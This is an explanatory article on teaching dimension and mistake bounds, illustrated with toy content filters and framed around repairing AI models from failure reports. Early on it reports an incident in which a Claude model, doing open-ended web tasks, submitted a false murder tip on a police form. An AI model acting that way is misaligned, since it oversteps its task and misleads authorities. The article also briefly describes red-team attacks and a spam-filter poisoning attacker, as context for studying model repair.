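# Teaching dimension: cooperative teachers and adversarial suppliers of counterexamples

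## Learners, targets and the people who supply examples

Computational learning theory, a branch of computer science, studies how much information a learner needs before it can perform a task correctly. Its standard models give the learner a random sample of cases. In two less familiar lines of work, someone chooses the cases deliberately. In one, an opponent picks them to keep the learner wrong for as long as possible, and the mistake bound is the number of errors this opponent can force from the best learner. In the other, a teacher who already knows the correct rule picks the most informative cases. Goldman and Kearns's *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1992) defines the teaching dimension as the number of cases the teacher has to show, for the hardest rule, before no other rule fits them.

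These measures are relevant to a routine job in AI development, repairing a model from reports of its failures. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes one such failure. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police page to indicate that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip went to spam and never reached the police. When Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, it said it was modifying its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior".

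One report like this fits both a rule against false statements to the police and a rule against submitting any form on a stranger's website, and those two rules would produce very different models. The next report might rule one of them out, or it might be another false police tip and add nothing, depending on who picks it. In Philadelphia the choice was largely chance, since the webpages were selected at random. A person who knew exactly what Anthropic wanted could have chosen a case that shows which rule was intended.

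### Instances, rules and consistent learners

An instance is one possible input, such as a prompt or a webpage with a form. A label is an answer for that input, and the simplest theory allows only two labels, for example "allow" and "block". An example is an instance together with its correct label. A rule gives a label to every instance. The concept class C is the set of rules the learner treats as possible, and the target is the one correct rule in C. *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) presents a class as a table with a row for each rule and a column for each instance. The learner sees a few cells of the target's row and has to work out which row it is.

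As examples come in, rows drop out. If S is the set of examples so far, the rules still possible are

C(S) = { c in C : c(x) = y for every example (x, y) in S }.

Learning theorists call C(S) the version space, a term that *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) takes from earlier work. A consistent learner always keeps its current rule in C(S), so the rule never contradicts an example the learner has already seen. Much of the theory assumes nothing more about the learner, which may choose any rule in C(S), even perversely. A counterexample is an example that the learner's current rule gets wrong. A supplier is whoever chooses the examples that the learner sees.

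In the AI case, the trained model is the learner and the behaviour its developer intends is the target. The suppliers of examples include users who complain and red teams, which are people or programs that search a model for failures so that its developer can fix them. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that trains against its developer's own models. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that 127 remote workers attacked GPT-5-Mini before and after protective training, and their success rate fell from 0.362 to 0.117.

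This mapping is a fairly loose idealisation. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) states the usual assumption that teacher and learner both know the full list of instances, labels and rules, and that only the teacher knows which rule is the target. Nobody can write down such a list for a large language model. Littlestone assumes a single correct function for the whole sequence of trials, whereas developers change their minds about what a model should do. A consistent learner always fits the examples it has seen, but a neural network may still get an example it has trained on wrong, or get it right only nine times in ten. A network may need more reports than the theory predicts because it forgets, or fewer because it generalises well from one report to similar cases.

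A developer who knows the target may still need examples if they can't convey it to the learner directly. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who wants students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. The geologist knows the boundaries but can't put them directly into the students' minds, and so picks out rock samples. In a second example, closer to AI, someone knows exactly what information they want to extract from a pile of web documents and can point to good specimens, but can't write the rule a machine would need.

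Developers can usually judge a single transcript, which amounts to labelling an instance, but approving a model's entire behaviour is much harder. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, made a similar point about human experts, writing that it may be unreasonable to expect them to say correctly whether a whole rule is right. As a practical substitute, Angluin suggested testing the rule on random cases and accepting it if it classifies them all correctly.

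### Two small filters

Two toy filters illustrate most of the theory. Filter (a) scores each request for severity from 1 to 1,000 and blocks everything at or above a cut-off t. Since t can be any whole number from 1, which blocks everything, to 1,001, which blocks nothing, there are 1,001 possible rules. Zhu and colleagues open their survey with the continuous version of this problem, where the threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 1.

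Filter (b) sorts prompts into 1,000 unordered types and must block exactly one type or none, so there are again 1,001 possible rules. Goldman and Kearns refer to this class as singletons and the empty set.

Shrunk to three instances, each filter has four rules:

| Rule in (a) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Rule in (b) | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | block | block | block | only type 1 | block | allow | allow |
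| t = 2 | allow | block | block | only type 2 | allow | block | allow |
| t = 3 | allow | allow | block | only type 3 | allow | allow | block |
| t = 4 | allow | allow | allow | none | allow | allow | allow |

The full-size filters all have the same number of columns and rows, so any difference in how hard they are to learn comes from how the labels are arranged in the table.

Suppose the learner in (a) has seen that level 400 is allowed and level 700 is blocked. The cut-off must then lie between 401 and 700, which leaves 300 of the 1,001 rules. In general, if the highest allowed level seen so far is p and the lowest blocked level is q, then q − p rules remain, and every other example the learner has seen is redundant. In (b), seeing that one type is allowed removes a single rule, so 300 such examples on different types still leave 701 rules. Seeing that a type is blocked removes every rule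 except the target.

Even within one filter, two reports of real failures can remove very different numbers of rules. If the true cut-off in (a) is 401 and the learner's current rule blocks nothing, every level from 401 to 1,000 is a counterexample. A report that level 1,000 should have been blocked removes only the rule that blocks nothing. A report about level 401 removes 600 rules, though a developer who only tallied failure reports would count the two equally.

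### Adversary, chance and teacher

*Learning Binary Relations and Total Orders* (Goldman, Rivest and Schapire, 1993) compares learning under different "directors", who decide the order of the instances. In each trial, the learner receives an instance, predicts its label and then hears the correct one. An adversary chooses the target as well as the order, knows the learner's algorithm, has unlimited computing power and wants as many mistakes as possible. A helpful teacher knows the target and the learner's past predictions and wants as few mistakes as possible. The order can also be random or chosen by the learner. Choosing the order helps the learner a great deal in (a). By asking each time about the middle of the range still in doubt, it finds the cut-off in at most ten questions, because ten halvings can separate 1,024 rules.

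In this theory, the adversary gives truthful labels and does harm only through its choice of instances. The attackers whom security researchers worry about can instead be teachers. Zhu and colleagues describe a spam filter that keeps adjusting its threshold to the mail it receives, and an attacker who knows the algorithm and sends specially designed emails until the threshold has moved far enough to let certain spam through. They class this attacker as a skilled teacher with a bad target. Whether a red-teamer resembles a teacher or an adversary therefore depends on which failures reach the developer and how much each of them rules out, not on how hostile the red-teamer is towards the model.

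A random supplier is the easiest to analyse. Suppose that filter (a) has an interior cut-off t, so that level t − 1 is allowed and level t is blocked, and that examples are drawn uniformly at random from the 1,000 levels, with repeats possible. The learner can be sure of t once it has seen both of these levels, and not before. The rules t and t − 1 disagree only about level t − 1, and the rules t and t + 1 disagree only about level t, so if either example is missing, a wrong rule still fits.

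Drawing both levels takes 1,500 draws on average. Each draw hits one of the two with probability 2/1,000, so the first takes 500 draws on average. Each later draw hits the other with probability 1/1,000, which takes another 1,000. At the extreme cut-offs, 1 and 1,001, a single level is enough to identify the cut-off, so the average is 1,000. Goldman and colleagues use a random order without repeats, which lowers the average for an interior cut-off to about 667.

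With a cut-off well inside the scale, 100 random draws cut the 1,001 rules to about 20 on average, and the remaining 1,400 draws are needed to eliminate all but one of those. Zhu and colleagues find the same pattern in the continuous case, where a random sample of n items leaves an uncertainty of roughly 1/n, so an error of 0.001 requires on the order of 1,000 items. Random sampling therefore soon gives a developer a filter that is slightly off, but finding the exact boundary takes many more draws. A teacher would simply show the two levels next to the cut-off.

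Comparing such figures across suppliers takes some caution because the theorists count different things. Littlestone counts mistakes, which is natural when an adversary chooses the examples, since it can keep repeating an instance the learner already knows and the number of examples then has no limit. Goldman and Kearns count all the examples shown, including those the learner would have got right anyway. Angluin counts equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a whole rule and receives either acceptance or a counterexample. Angluin requires the method to work whichever counterexample comes back.

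A single step in (a) can add to the count of examples without adding to the count of mistakes. Suppose the target is 401, the learner's current rule is 500, and the learner is shown that level 700 is blocked. Its rule already blocks level 700, so it has made no mistake and has no reason to propose a new rule. The same happens on a larger scale with the random draws. With the cut-off at 501, the 1,500 draws include on average fewer than 14 that rule anything out, and a consistent learner can make a mistake only on one of those. Random draws therefore supply useful examples very slowly here, but they cause few mistakes.

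Goldman and Kearns show that the measures are equal when a teacher picks the instances. If the teacher chooses them as well as possible, the largest number of mistakes a consistent learner can make equals the teaching dimension. While a second rule remains possible, some consistent learner might follow it and get the next instance wrong, but once only the target is left, no further mistake can occur.

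## The adversarial supplier and the mistake bound

A helpful teacher can limit a consistent learner's mistakes to the teaching dimension. An adversary tries to increase them, in a game that Littlestone set out. In each round the adversary picks an instance, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the correct one. The learner may then change its rule before the next round, and the game has no fixed length. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, point out that the adversary gains nothing by repeating an instance, because a learner that remembers earlier labels will get it right. Theorists write the mistake bound as Mopt.

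Papers differ on when the adversary has to choose the target. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) makes it choose before the first round. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) lets it wait, as long as each label fits some rule in the class that also agrees with all the earlier labels. In filter (a), an adversary that waits can label level 400 allowed and level 700 blocked and still have 300 cut-offs to choose from.

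Waiting to choose the target gives the adversary no advantage against a deterministic learner. The adversary knows the learner's algorithm, so it can simulate the whole game, see which rule survives and name that rule as the target at the start. If two rules remain and they disagree about an instance, the adversary can make a deterministic learner wrong for certain, but a learner that tosses a coin is wrong only half the time. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) gives an exact formula for the expected mistakes of randomised learners. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (Chase and Mehalel, 2026) cites the known result that randomising at most halves the total. Littlestone's results are about deterministic learners.

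### Halving the list of rules

A learner can be consistent and still do very badly. Suppose that in filter (a) the learner starts by blocking nothing, and after each correction makes the smallest change that fits. The adversary shows level 1,000 and says it should be blocked, so the learner moves its cut-off to 1,000. The adversary then does the same with level 999, then 998, and so on down the scale, causing 1,000 mistakes in all. No consistent learner can do worse, because each mistake rules out at least the rule the learner was using, and one of the 1,001 rules must remain. A developer who fixes only the reported failure, and nothing near it, is making the same kind of minimal correction.

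The halving algorithm does much better. The learner keeps a list of all the rules that fit the examples so far and, for each new instance, predicts the label that most of those rules give. If the prediction is wrong, the majority was wrong, and at least half of the list drops out. After m mistakes, at most |C|/2^m rules remain. The target always stays on the list, so |C|/2^m is at least 1, which means that

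m ≤ log2 |C|.

With 1,001 rules, log2 |C| is about 9.97, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes. Finding the cut-off by asking about the middle of the range could take ten questions, because an unlucky learner may keep getting the larger part of an uneven split. A mistake under halving always leaves the smaller part, so in the longest possible run of mistakes the number of remaining rules goes 1,001, 500, 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3, 1.

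The proof uses only the number of rules, so it gives the same limit of nine for filter (b), where the true figure is one. The learner blocks nothing until the adversary corrects it. It is therefore right about every allowed type, and the first correction reveals the blocked type, which is the whole target. The adversary can always force that one mistake by showing any type and contradicting the learner's prediction. The number of types makes no difference. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers a version with one type for every real number, and the answer is still one.

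This solution works only if the learner may propose "block nothing". Suppose the developer knows that exactly one of the 1,000 types must be blocked, which removes "block nothing" from the class. A learner that may only propose rules from the class must then always block some type. The adversary can show that type and say it should be allowed, forcing 999 mistakes in total. If the learner instead guesses at random among the remaining rules, it makes about 6.5 mistakes on average against an adversary who shows 999 allowed types in turn. Chase and Mehalel prove that, for any class with a finite mistake bound, a randomised learner restricted in this way can keep its expected mistakes over T rounds to the order of Mopt × log T, and that some classes require that many.

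The restriction may suit AI repair better than Littlestone's freer learner does. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, observe that developers usually update a model by changing parameters within a fixed architecture, which keeps the model in a given class. But a neural network's class is so large that it probably includes most of the cautious defaults a developer would want.

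### Mistake trees

The number of rules doesn't explain why one filter takes nine mistakes to learn and the other takes one. Littlestone's exact measure is the depth of a mistake tree. The instance at the top splits the class into the rules that block it and the rules that allow it. Each side is then split by another instance, which need not be the same for both. A mistake tree is complete to depth d if each of its 2^d paths has d splits and ends with at least one rule. The Littlestone dimension, L(C), is the largest d for which the class has a complete tree. According to *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020), the name seems to date from a 2009 paper.

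The trees for the three-instance versions of the filters can be worked out by hand. For filter (a), the tree has level 2 at the top. The rules t = 1 and t = 2 block level 2, and level 1 separates them. The rules t = 3 and t = 4 allow it, and level 3 separates them. All four paths end in a rule, so the tree is complete to depth 2. For filter (b), only one rule blocks whichever type is at the top. That side can't split again, so the largest complete tree has depth 1.

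The same reasoning gives a formula for any finite class. Write C(x, block) for the rules in C that block x and C(x, allow) for those that allow it. A class with one rule has dimension 0, and for a larger class

L(C) = 1 + max over x of min( L(C(x, block)), L(C(x, allow)) ),

where x ranges over the instances on which the rules disagree. The minimum is there because a complete tree needs both sides to be equally deep.

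Daga and Ramu use this formula to give a short proof of a result about cut-offs, which they credit to Maass and Turán. Any question about a run of s neighbouring cut-offs splits it into two shorter runs. The smaller run has at most s/2 cut-offs, and an even split achieves this, so the dimension is log2 s rounded down, which is 9 for 1,001 cut-offs.

Daga and Ramu's main result is about a filter that blocks a band of levels and so has two boundaries. For 1,000 levels, their formula gives 18 mistakes, twice the figure for one cut-off. The obvious learner allows everything until its first correction, then finds each end of the band by binary search. Binary search is optimal for a single boundary, but here the adversary can sometimes force one more mistake from this learner than from the best one. On a scale of seven levels, for example, it can force five mistakes instead of four. Daga and Ramu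 found such a gap for 50,847 of the scale lengths below 100,000.

### Why the depth equals the mistake bound

Littlestone's theorem is that Mopt(C) = L(C). One half of the proof is a strategy for the adversary. Given a complete mistake tree of depth d, the adversary shows the instance at the top, waits for the prediction and announces the opposite label. It then moves down the branch for that label and repeats the process, so the learner is wrong d times. At least one rule agrees with every label along the path, and the adversary declares that rule to be the target. So every deterministic learner makes at least L(C) mistakes on some sequence.

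The other half needs a learner that never makes more mistakes than this. Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm keeps the same list of rules as the halving algorithm. For a new instance x, it computes the Littlestone dimension of the rules that block x and of the rules that allow x, then predicts the label given by the group with the larger dimension.

Suppose the rules on the list have dimension k. The two sides can't both have dimension k, because then a complete tree of depth k would fit under each branch of x, making a complete tree of depth k + 1. So at least one side has dimension k − 1 or less. The learner predicts the side with the larger dimension, and if it is wrong, the other side remains. Each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one, and a correct prediction never raises it, since removing rules can't make a deeper tree possible. After L(C) mistakes, the dimension is 0.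 Only one rule can then remain, because any two rules disagree about some instance, and that instance alone makes a tree of depth 1. The remaining rule is the target, so the learner makes no more mistakes.

Littlestone gives a class of nine rules on eight instances for which the optimal learner beats halving. Five of the rules each block a different one of the first five instances and allow everything else. The other four all block the sixth instance and between them cover every combination of labels on the last two. The adversary opens with the sixth instance. Five rules allow it and four block it, so the halving learner predicts "allow". The adversary says "block", which leaves the four rules, and then forces a mistake on each of the last two instances, for three in total. The optimal learner considers how many more mistakes the adversary could force, rather than how many rules remain.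 It predicts "block", because the adversary could force two more mistakes with the four rules but only one with the five. If that prediction is wrong, the learner can make only one more mistake, so its total never exceeds two.

Recent papers state the theorem more generally. Chase and Mehalel's version allows infinite classes, and the adversary can force exactly min(T, L(C)) mistakes in T rounds. By the halving argument, Mopt is at most log2 |C|. *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (Doliwa, Fan and colleagues, 2014) shows that Mopt is at least the recursive teaching dimension, the number of examples needed when teacher and learner both set aside the easiest-to-teach rules first.

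### Scales with no smallest step

If filter (a) scores severity as a real number between 0 and 1, the mistake bound becomes infinite. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) builds the tree from midpoints. The top instance is 0.5, the next two are 0.25 and 0.75, and each later instance is the midpoint of the range still open on its branch. There is always another midpoint, so the tree never ends. The adversary can contradict the learner in every round, and some cut-off will still fit all the adversary's answers so far.

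A class can have an infinite mistake bound even if the learner makes only finitely many mistakes in every game. Suppose instead that the levels are whole numbers with no upper limit. The learner allows everything until its first correction. If that comes at level q, at most q cut-offs remain, and halving limits the later mistakes to log2 q. The adversary can make q as large as it likes, so no single number bounds the mistakes in every game, but its first correction limits the mistakes that follow. If q is a million, the adversary can force at most 19 more. Bousquet and colleagues prove that if a class has a tree of infinite depth, the adversary can force a mistake in every round. Otherwise, the learner has a strategy that makes only finitely many mistakes against any adversary, though perhaps with no limit fixed in advance. Having trees of every finite depth, as the whole-number class does,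 isn't enough for the adversary to force mistakes forever.

On the real line, an adversary can keep finding mistakes forever, but mistakes can become very rare in ordinary use. A learner that always puts its cut-off at the middle of the range still in doubt at least halves that range with each mistake, whichever point the adversary picks. After 20 mistakes, the range is less than a millionth of the scale. If ordinary requests are spread evenly over the scale, fewer than one in a million falls inside the range, but an adversary who picks only points there finds a new mistake every time.

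*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) uses cut-offs to contrast random inputs with adversarial ones. For random inputs, the relevant measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of instances on which the rules can produce every combination of labels. Cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1, since no cut-off blocks the lower of two levels and allows the higher. For adversarial inputs, the relevant measure is the Littlestone dimension, which is infinite for cut-offs.

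A developer whose model has even one boundary of this kind could therefore receive a genuine new failure report after every repair, however good the repairs are. The number of reports would be a poor measure of progress. Better measures would be how much of the scale is still in doubt, or how often ordinary users run into a failure.

A developer can also end the process by fixing a precision. Rounding the score to 1,000 levels brings the limit back to nine mistakes, and using a million levels adds only ten more. Even if a computer stores the score as a 64-bit number, there are fewer than 2^62 values between 0 and 1, so the adversary can force at most 61 mistakes. Endless mistakes are therefore possible only in the idealised case of unlimited precision, and a finer scale adds fairly few mistakes.

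A rule with many separate boundaries has a higher mistake bound. Daga and Ramu prove that when a rule consists of independent parts on separate sets of instances, the Littlestone dimensions add up. A filter with its own 1,000-level cut-off for each of 50 unrelated topics has a mistake bound of 50 × 9 = 450. Linear classifiers, which separate points in d-dimensional space with a flat boundary, behave similarly. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2023) report in *Self-Directed Linear Classification* that an adversary can force on the order of d log n mistakes over n points. They also prove that a random order leads to about as many mistakes, even when the points themselves are random. If an AI model's intended behaviour has many boundaries and learning one doesn't help locate the others, repairs are likely to take many reports, whoever supplies them.

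### No charge for correct predictions, and no signal to stop

The adversary can delay a hard instance for as long as it likes, so no theorem can limit how many rounds pass before the last mistake. Correct predictions don't add to the mistake count, and the learner can even ignore them. The halving proof still works if the learner crosses rules off its list only after mistakes. Littlestone shows that any learner with a mistake bound can be converted, with the same bound, into one that changes its rule only after a mistake. A developer who keeps only the failure reports therefore has the same worst-case mistake bound as one who also keeps records of correct behaviour.

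Counting only mistakes can make a slow method look excellent. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a learner can find a cut-off with one mistake if it chooses the order of the examples. It can start at level 1 and move up, predicting "allow" each time, until it makes its first mistake at the cut-off. If the cut-off is 900, it makes 899 correct predictions before that mistake. If a person had to check every prediction, the ten questions of a binary search would take far less work.

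The learner also can't tell from the mistake bound when it has finished learning. A learner in filter (a) that has made eight mistakes may go a year without another while the adversary holds back an example that would cause a ninth. The learner can be sure of its rule only when its examples rule out every other one, and the adversary can prevent that. In filter (b), suppose the target is "none" and the adversary shows every type except the last. The learner has made no mistakes and its rule is already correct, but "block only type 1,000" also fits everything it has seen. To tell the two rules apart, it needs the missing example or an equivalence query.

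## The teaching dimension: convincing every consistent learner

A cooperative teacher supplies the decisive examples that an adversary would hold back, and tries to use as few as possible. A teaching set for a target c is a set of examples that fits c and no other rule in the class. In terms of the version space, T is a teaching set for c when C(T) = {c}. The teaching dimension of a single rule, TD(c), is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of a class is the figure for its hardest rule:

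TD(C) = max over c in C of TD(c).

The teacher may use a different teaching set for each target. Goldman and Kearns presented this definition at a conference in 1991 and in a journal in 1995, and thank Manfred Warmuth for providing it. Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, reached the same idea independently. They call a teaching set a key, and count a class as teachable if the size of its keys grows at most polynomially with the length of the instances. Goldman and Kearns instead assign each class an exact number.

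### The choice of examples as a code

A teaching set works for every consistent learner because only one rule in the class is consistent with it. A teacher who knew the particular learner could often use fewer examples, but Goldman and Kearns wanted to exclude collusion. Suppose the teacher and the learner in filter (a) agree beforehand that the level the teacher shows is the cut-off, and that showing nothing means a cut-off of 1,001. The teacher can then convey any of the 1,001 rules with at most one example, and the learner doesn't need its label. The same trick works for any class with at least as many instances as rules. If the definition allowed such codes, every such class would have a teaching dimension of 1 or less, however complicated its rules.

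A teacher and a single learner can still use a private code even if the learner must be consistent. When the learner sees level 400 labelled "block", it can choose a cut-off of 400, which fits the example. But another consistent learner might choose 250, and the teacher has to convince both, so the code is useless.

Shinohara and Miyano use a code of this kind in one of their proofs. The two parties number all the rules, and the teacher gives the target's number in binary, with one instance standing for 0 and another for 1. Ten examples are enough for any class of up to 1,024 rules. When such codes are allowed, the classes that a learner can learn from a polynomial number of selected examples are exactly those it can learn from a polynomial number of random ones. Shinohara and Miyano conclude that teachers are in some sense worthless under these conditions, although a teacher may still save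 the learner computing time.

Goldman and Kearns describe a model by Jackson and Tomkins with a less strict safeguard. The teacher tailors the examples to a particular learner, but even a hostile teacher must not be able to make that learner adopt a rule that contradicts the examples. Jackson and Tomkins found that the teacher still has to eliminate every rule but the target.

### Mistakes by the worst consistent learner

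Goldman and colleagues call a learner consistent if, in each trial, at least one rule in the class agrees with both its prediction and all the earlier examples. The rule can change from one trial to the next. To prove that the teaching dimension equals the most mistakes such a learner can make under a helpful teacher, one has to show that the number of mistakes never exceeds the teaching dimension and sometimes reaches it.

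The number of mistakes can't exceed TD(C) because the teacher can begin with the smallest teaching set for the target. That set contains at most TD(C) examples, and a consistent learner makes no mistakes after seeing it.

A teacher who chooses the order of the instances can't always keep the number of mistakes below TD(C). Take a target whose smallest teaching set has TD(C) examples, and a consistent learner that predicts the wrong label whenever some remaining rule gives that label. The learner doesn't know the target, but the worst case includes learners that happen to guess this badly. Let M be the set of examples the learner gets wrong. The other examples eliminate no rules, because all the remaining rules already agree on their labels. So by the time the teacher has gone through every instance, the examples in M have eliminated every rule except the target. M is therefore a teaching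 set, and it has at least TD(C) members whatever order the teacher chose.

In filter (a) with a cut-off of 401, the teacher might show level 400, for which this learner predicts "block", and then level 401, for which it predicts "allow". Both predictions are wrong, and the learner can make no further mistakes after them.

Watching the learner's predictions doesn't help the teacher. Balbach and Zeugmann explain in *Recent Developments in Algorithmic Teaching* that a consistent learner's current rule doesn't help predict its next one. The teacher can rely only on the next rule fitting the examples, which the teacher already knew without watching.

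The mistake bound Mopt counts the mistakes the best learner makes when an adversary supplies the examples. The teaching dimension counts the examples that the worst consistent learner needs when the supplier is as helpful as possible. Either can be larger, depending on the class.

### Teaching cut-offs, boxes and lists of conditions

Teaching a cut-off inside the scale takes two examples, the levels on either side of it. A finer scale raises the mistake bound but not the number of examples needed.

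The number of examples a teacher needs grows with the number of boundaries, as boxes illustrate. Suppose a filter scores each request on two scales of 20 levels and blocks it if the first score is from 5 to 12 and the second is from 8 to 15. The blocked requests form a box on a 20 by 20 grid. The teacher shows two opposite corners of this target box, (5, 8) and (12, 15), with the label "block". Any box that contains both corners contains the whole target. The teacher also shows the points just outside those corners, (4, 8), (5, 7), (13, 15) and (12, 16), with the label "allow". A box that contains both corners and extends past the target on any side must contain at least one of these four points, so only the target fits all six examples.

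The same method in d dimensions uses two corners and d outside neighbours of each, which makes 2 + 2d examples. Goldman and Kearns also prove that no smaller set works for a box away from the edge of the grid. If the teacher showed only one blocked point, a box consisting of just that point would also fit. Pushing any one of the target's 2d sides out by one level gives a larger box. No point outside the target lies in more than one of these larger boxes, so the teacher needs a separate "allow" example to rule out each one.

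Each scale of 20 levels has 20 × 21 / 2 = 210 possible ranges, so the grid has 210 × 210 = 44,100 boxes. The halving algorithm makes at most 15 mistakes, because log2 44,100 is about 15.4. The teacher's six examples limit every consistent learner to six mistakes. With ten scales instead of two, the limits are 77 mistakes for halving and 22 with the teacher.

In another of Goldman and Kearns's classes, which they call monomials, each rule is a list of conditions that must all hold. Take five yes-or-no features of a request, v1 to v5, and a filter that blocks a request when v1 is absent and v2 and v5 are both present. Each feature can be required, forbidden or irrelevant, so there are 3^5 = 243 possible rules. The teacher can identify the target with five examples, where 1 means that the feature is present:

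| v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | Label | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | block | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | block | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | allow | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | allow | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | allow | 1 |

The two blocked requests differ on v3 and v4, so the target rule can't contain a condition on either. They agree on the other three features, which leaves eight rules, one for each way of keeping or dropping the conditions "not v1", "v2" and "v5". Each allowed request breaks exactly one of these conditions, so that condition must be in the rule, which halves the number of remaining rules.

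In general, a list of r conditions on n features takes r + 2 examples, or n + 1 if the list covers every feature. Irrelevant features therefore add at most one example. With 100 features, three conditions still take five examples, whereas the counting argument only guarantees that halving makes at most 158 mistakes. For filters that combine several such lists, Goldman and Kearns build teaching sets from those for the single lists. Finding the smallest teaching set is computationally hard in general, but these classes are regular enough for a simple recipe to work.

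### The cost of certifying "block nothing"

In filter (b), the teacher needs only one example to teach any rule that blocks a type. If the target blocks nothing, each example removes only one rule, so the teacher has to show all 1,000 types and the teaching dimension is 1,000. No class of 1,001 rules can have a higher teaching dimension, since one example is enough to eliminate each of the target's 1,000 rivals. An adversary can force only one mistake in this class.

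The difference arises because a teaching set must rule out every rule except the target, whereas the mistake bound counts corrections. If the target is "none", a learner that starts out blocking nothing needs no correction. The 1,000 examples only rule out the other rules, and a log of the learner's failures would contain none of them, because it would have labelled them all correctly. In filter (a), two examples are enough to certify the cut-off, but correction can take more because an adversary can choose less useful examples.

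If a learner chooses which instances to ask about and stops once it is sure of the target, the labeled instances must form a teaching set. Goldman and Kearns conclude that the number of questions needed in the worst case is at least the teaching dimension. In filter (b), the learner may have to ask about all 1,000 types.

The same jump occurs in other classes when they gain a rule that blocks nothing. Adding "allow everything" to the 44,100 boxes raises the teaching dimension from 6 to 400, because any single cell of the grid could be a box and the teacher has to rule out each one. Halving still makes at most 15 mistakes. For lists of conditions, Balbach and Zeugmann give a teaching dimension of 2^n instead of n + 1, presumably because they include contradictory lists, which no request can satisfy. With five features, the teacher would have to show all 32 possible requests to certify such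 a list. Shinohara and Miyano use a version of filter (b), with bit strings as the types, as their example of a class that is learnable but not teachable.

Balbach and Zeugmann find it counterintuitive that such a simple class has the highest possible teaching dimension, and they discuss averaging over the rules instead. In filter (b), 1,000 rules need one example each and "block nothing" needs 1,000, so the average is 2,000/1,001, or just under 2. This average is reasonable if all the rules are equally likely to be the target. But "block nothing" is the target whenever the filter has nothing to catch, which may well be the most common situation for a developer.

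### Teaching sets as test suites

A software tester wants to conclude from a finite number of passed tests that a program is correct on every input. This conclusion follows only if every incorrect program the tester might have would fail at least one of the tests. The test inputs, together with the correct outputs, must therefore be a teaching set for the correct program. Goldman and Kearns note the similarity to Romanik and Smith's work on testing geometric objects, which had independently arrived at the six examples for a two-dimensional box.

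In *Using Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension to Analyze the Testing Complexity of Program Segments*, Romanik and Vitter define a test set for a program in this way, relative to a class of programs. If the class contains only polynomials of degree at most n, then n + 1 inputs are enough, because that many points determine the polynomial. If the programs may contain a single if-then-else statement, some of them have no finite test set. Romanik and Vitter's example is a program that tests whether 0 is less than 3 and, since it always is, outputs x + 2 for every input x. For any finite set of test inputs with largest value m, another program in the class outputs x + 2 up to m and x − 2 beyond it, so it passes every test.

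Such a certificate is therefore only as good as the assumption about which programs are possible. The procedure in *Testing Simple Polygons* (Arkin, Belleville and colleagues, 1993) tolerates some error in its assumption. It verifies an n-sided polygon by checking whether 5n chosen points lie inside or outside it, and it works even if the object under test has n + 1 corners. Anyone who tests an AI model on a finite set of prompts has to make a similar assumption about how the model could behave on other prompts, and can't get that assumption from the tests.

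Anthony, Brightwell and colleagues (1992), in *On Exact Specification by Examples*, call the size of a rule's smallest teaching set its specification number. They study linearly separable rules, which block a request when a weighted sum of its yes-or-no features reaches a threshold. Each of these rules has exactly one smallest teaching set, so any two teachers who use the fewest possible examples for the same rule must pick the same ones.

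Exact certification may also require more than a tester needs. *Approximate Testing and Learnability* (Romanik, 1992) considers examples that only have to distinguish the target from rules that differ from it by more than a given error. Goldman and Kearns suggest the same relaxation for teaching. For a cut-off on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, no finite set of examples certifies the target exactly, because another cut-off always fits between the highest allowed and the lowest blocked example. But two examples 0.001 apart on either side of the target limit the error to 0.001. In filter (b), if all types are equally common, every rival of "block nothing" is wrong on 0.1% of requests. A tester who tolerates that error rate needs no examples, while one who tolerates slightly less needs all 1,000. The tolerance has to take account of harm as well as frequency, since the one type that a rival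 gets wrong may matter more than the other 999.

### Teaching compared with random examples

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the measure for random inputs. It is the size of the largest set of instances that the class shatters, meaning that its rules produce every combination of labels on the set. Goldman and Kearns cite a result by Blumer and colleagues that, apart from terms for accuracy and confidence, the VC dimension determines how many random examples a learner needs to find an approximately correct rule.

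The teaching dimension can be far higher than the VC dimension. In filter (b) no rule blocks two types, so the class shatters no pair of types and its VC dimension is 1, while its teaching dimension is 1,000. Goldman and Kearns prove this for the mirror image of the class, in which each rule labels at most one instance as negative. *Teaching Dimensions* (Li, 2017) gives the VC dimension of that mirror image as 2, but its argument shows only that no set of three instances can be shattered. Goldman and Kearns's proof shows that no pair can be shattered either.

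It can also be lower. Goldman and Kearns construct a class in which each rule blocks one instance of its own, like a badge, and labels a few further instances with its own number in binary. With four rules, the table looks like this:

| Rule | Badge 0 | Badge 1 | Badge 2 | Badge 3 | Digit 1 | Digit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | block | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| 1 | allow | block | allow | allow | allow | block |
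| 2 | allow | allow | block | allow | block | allow |
| 3 | allow | allow | allow | block | block | block |

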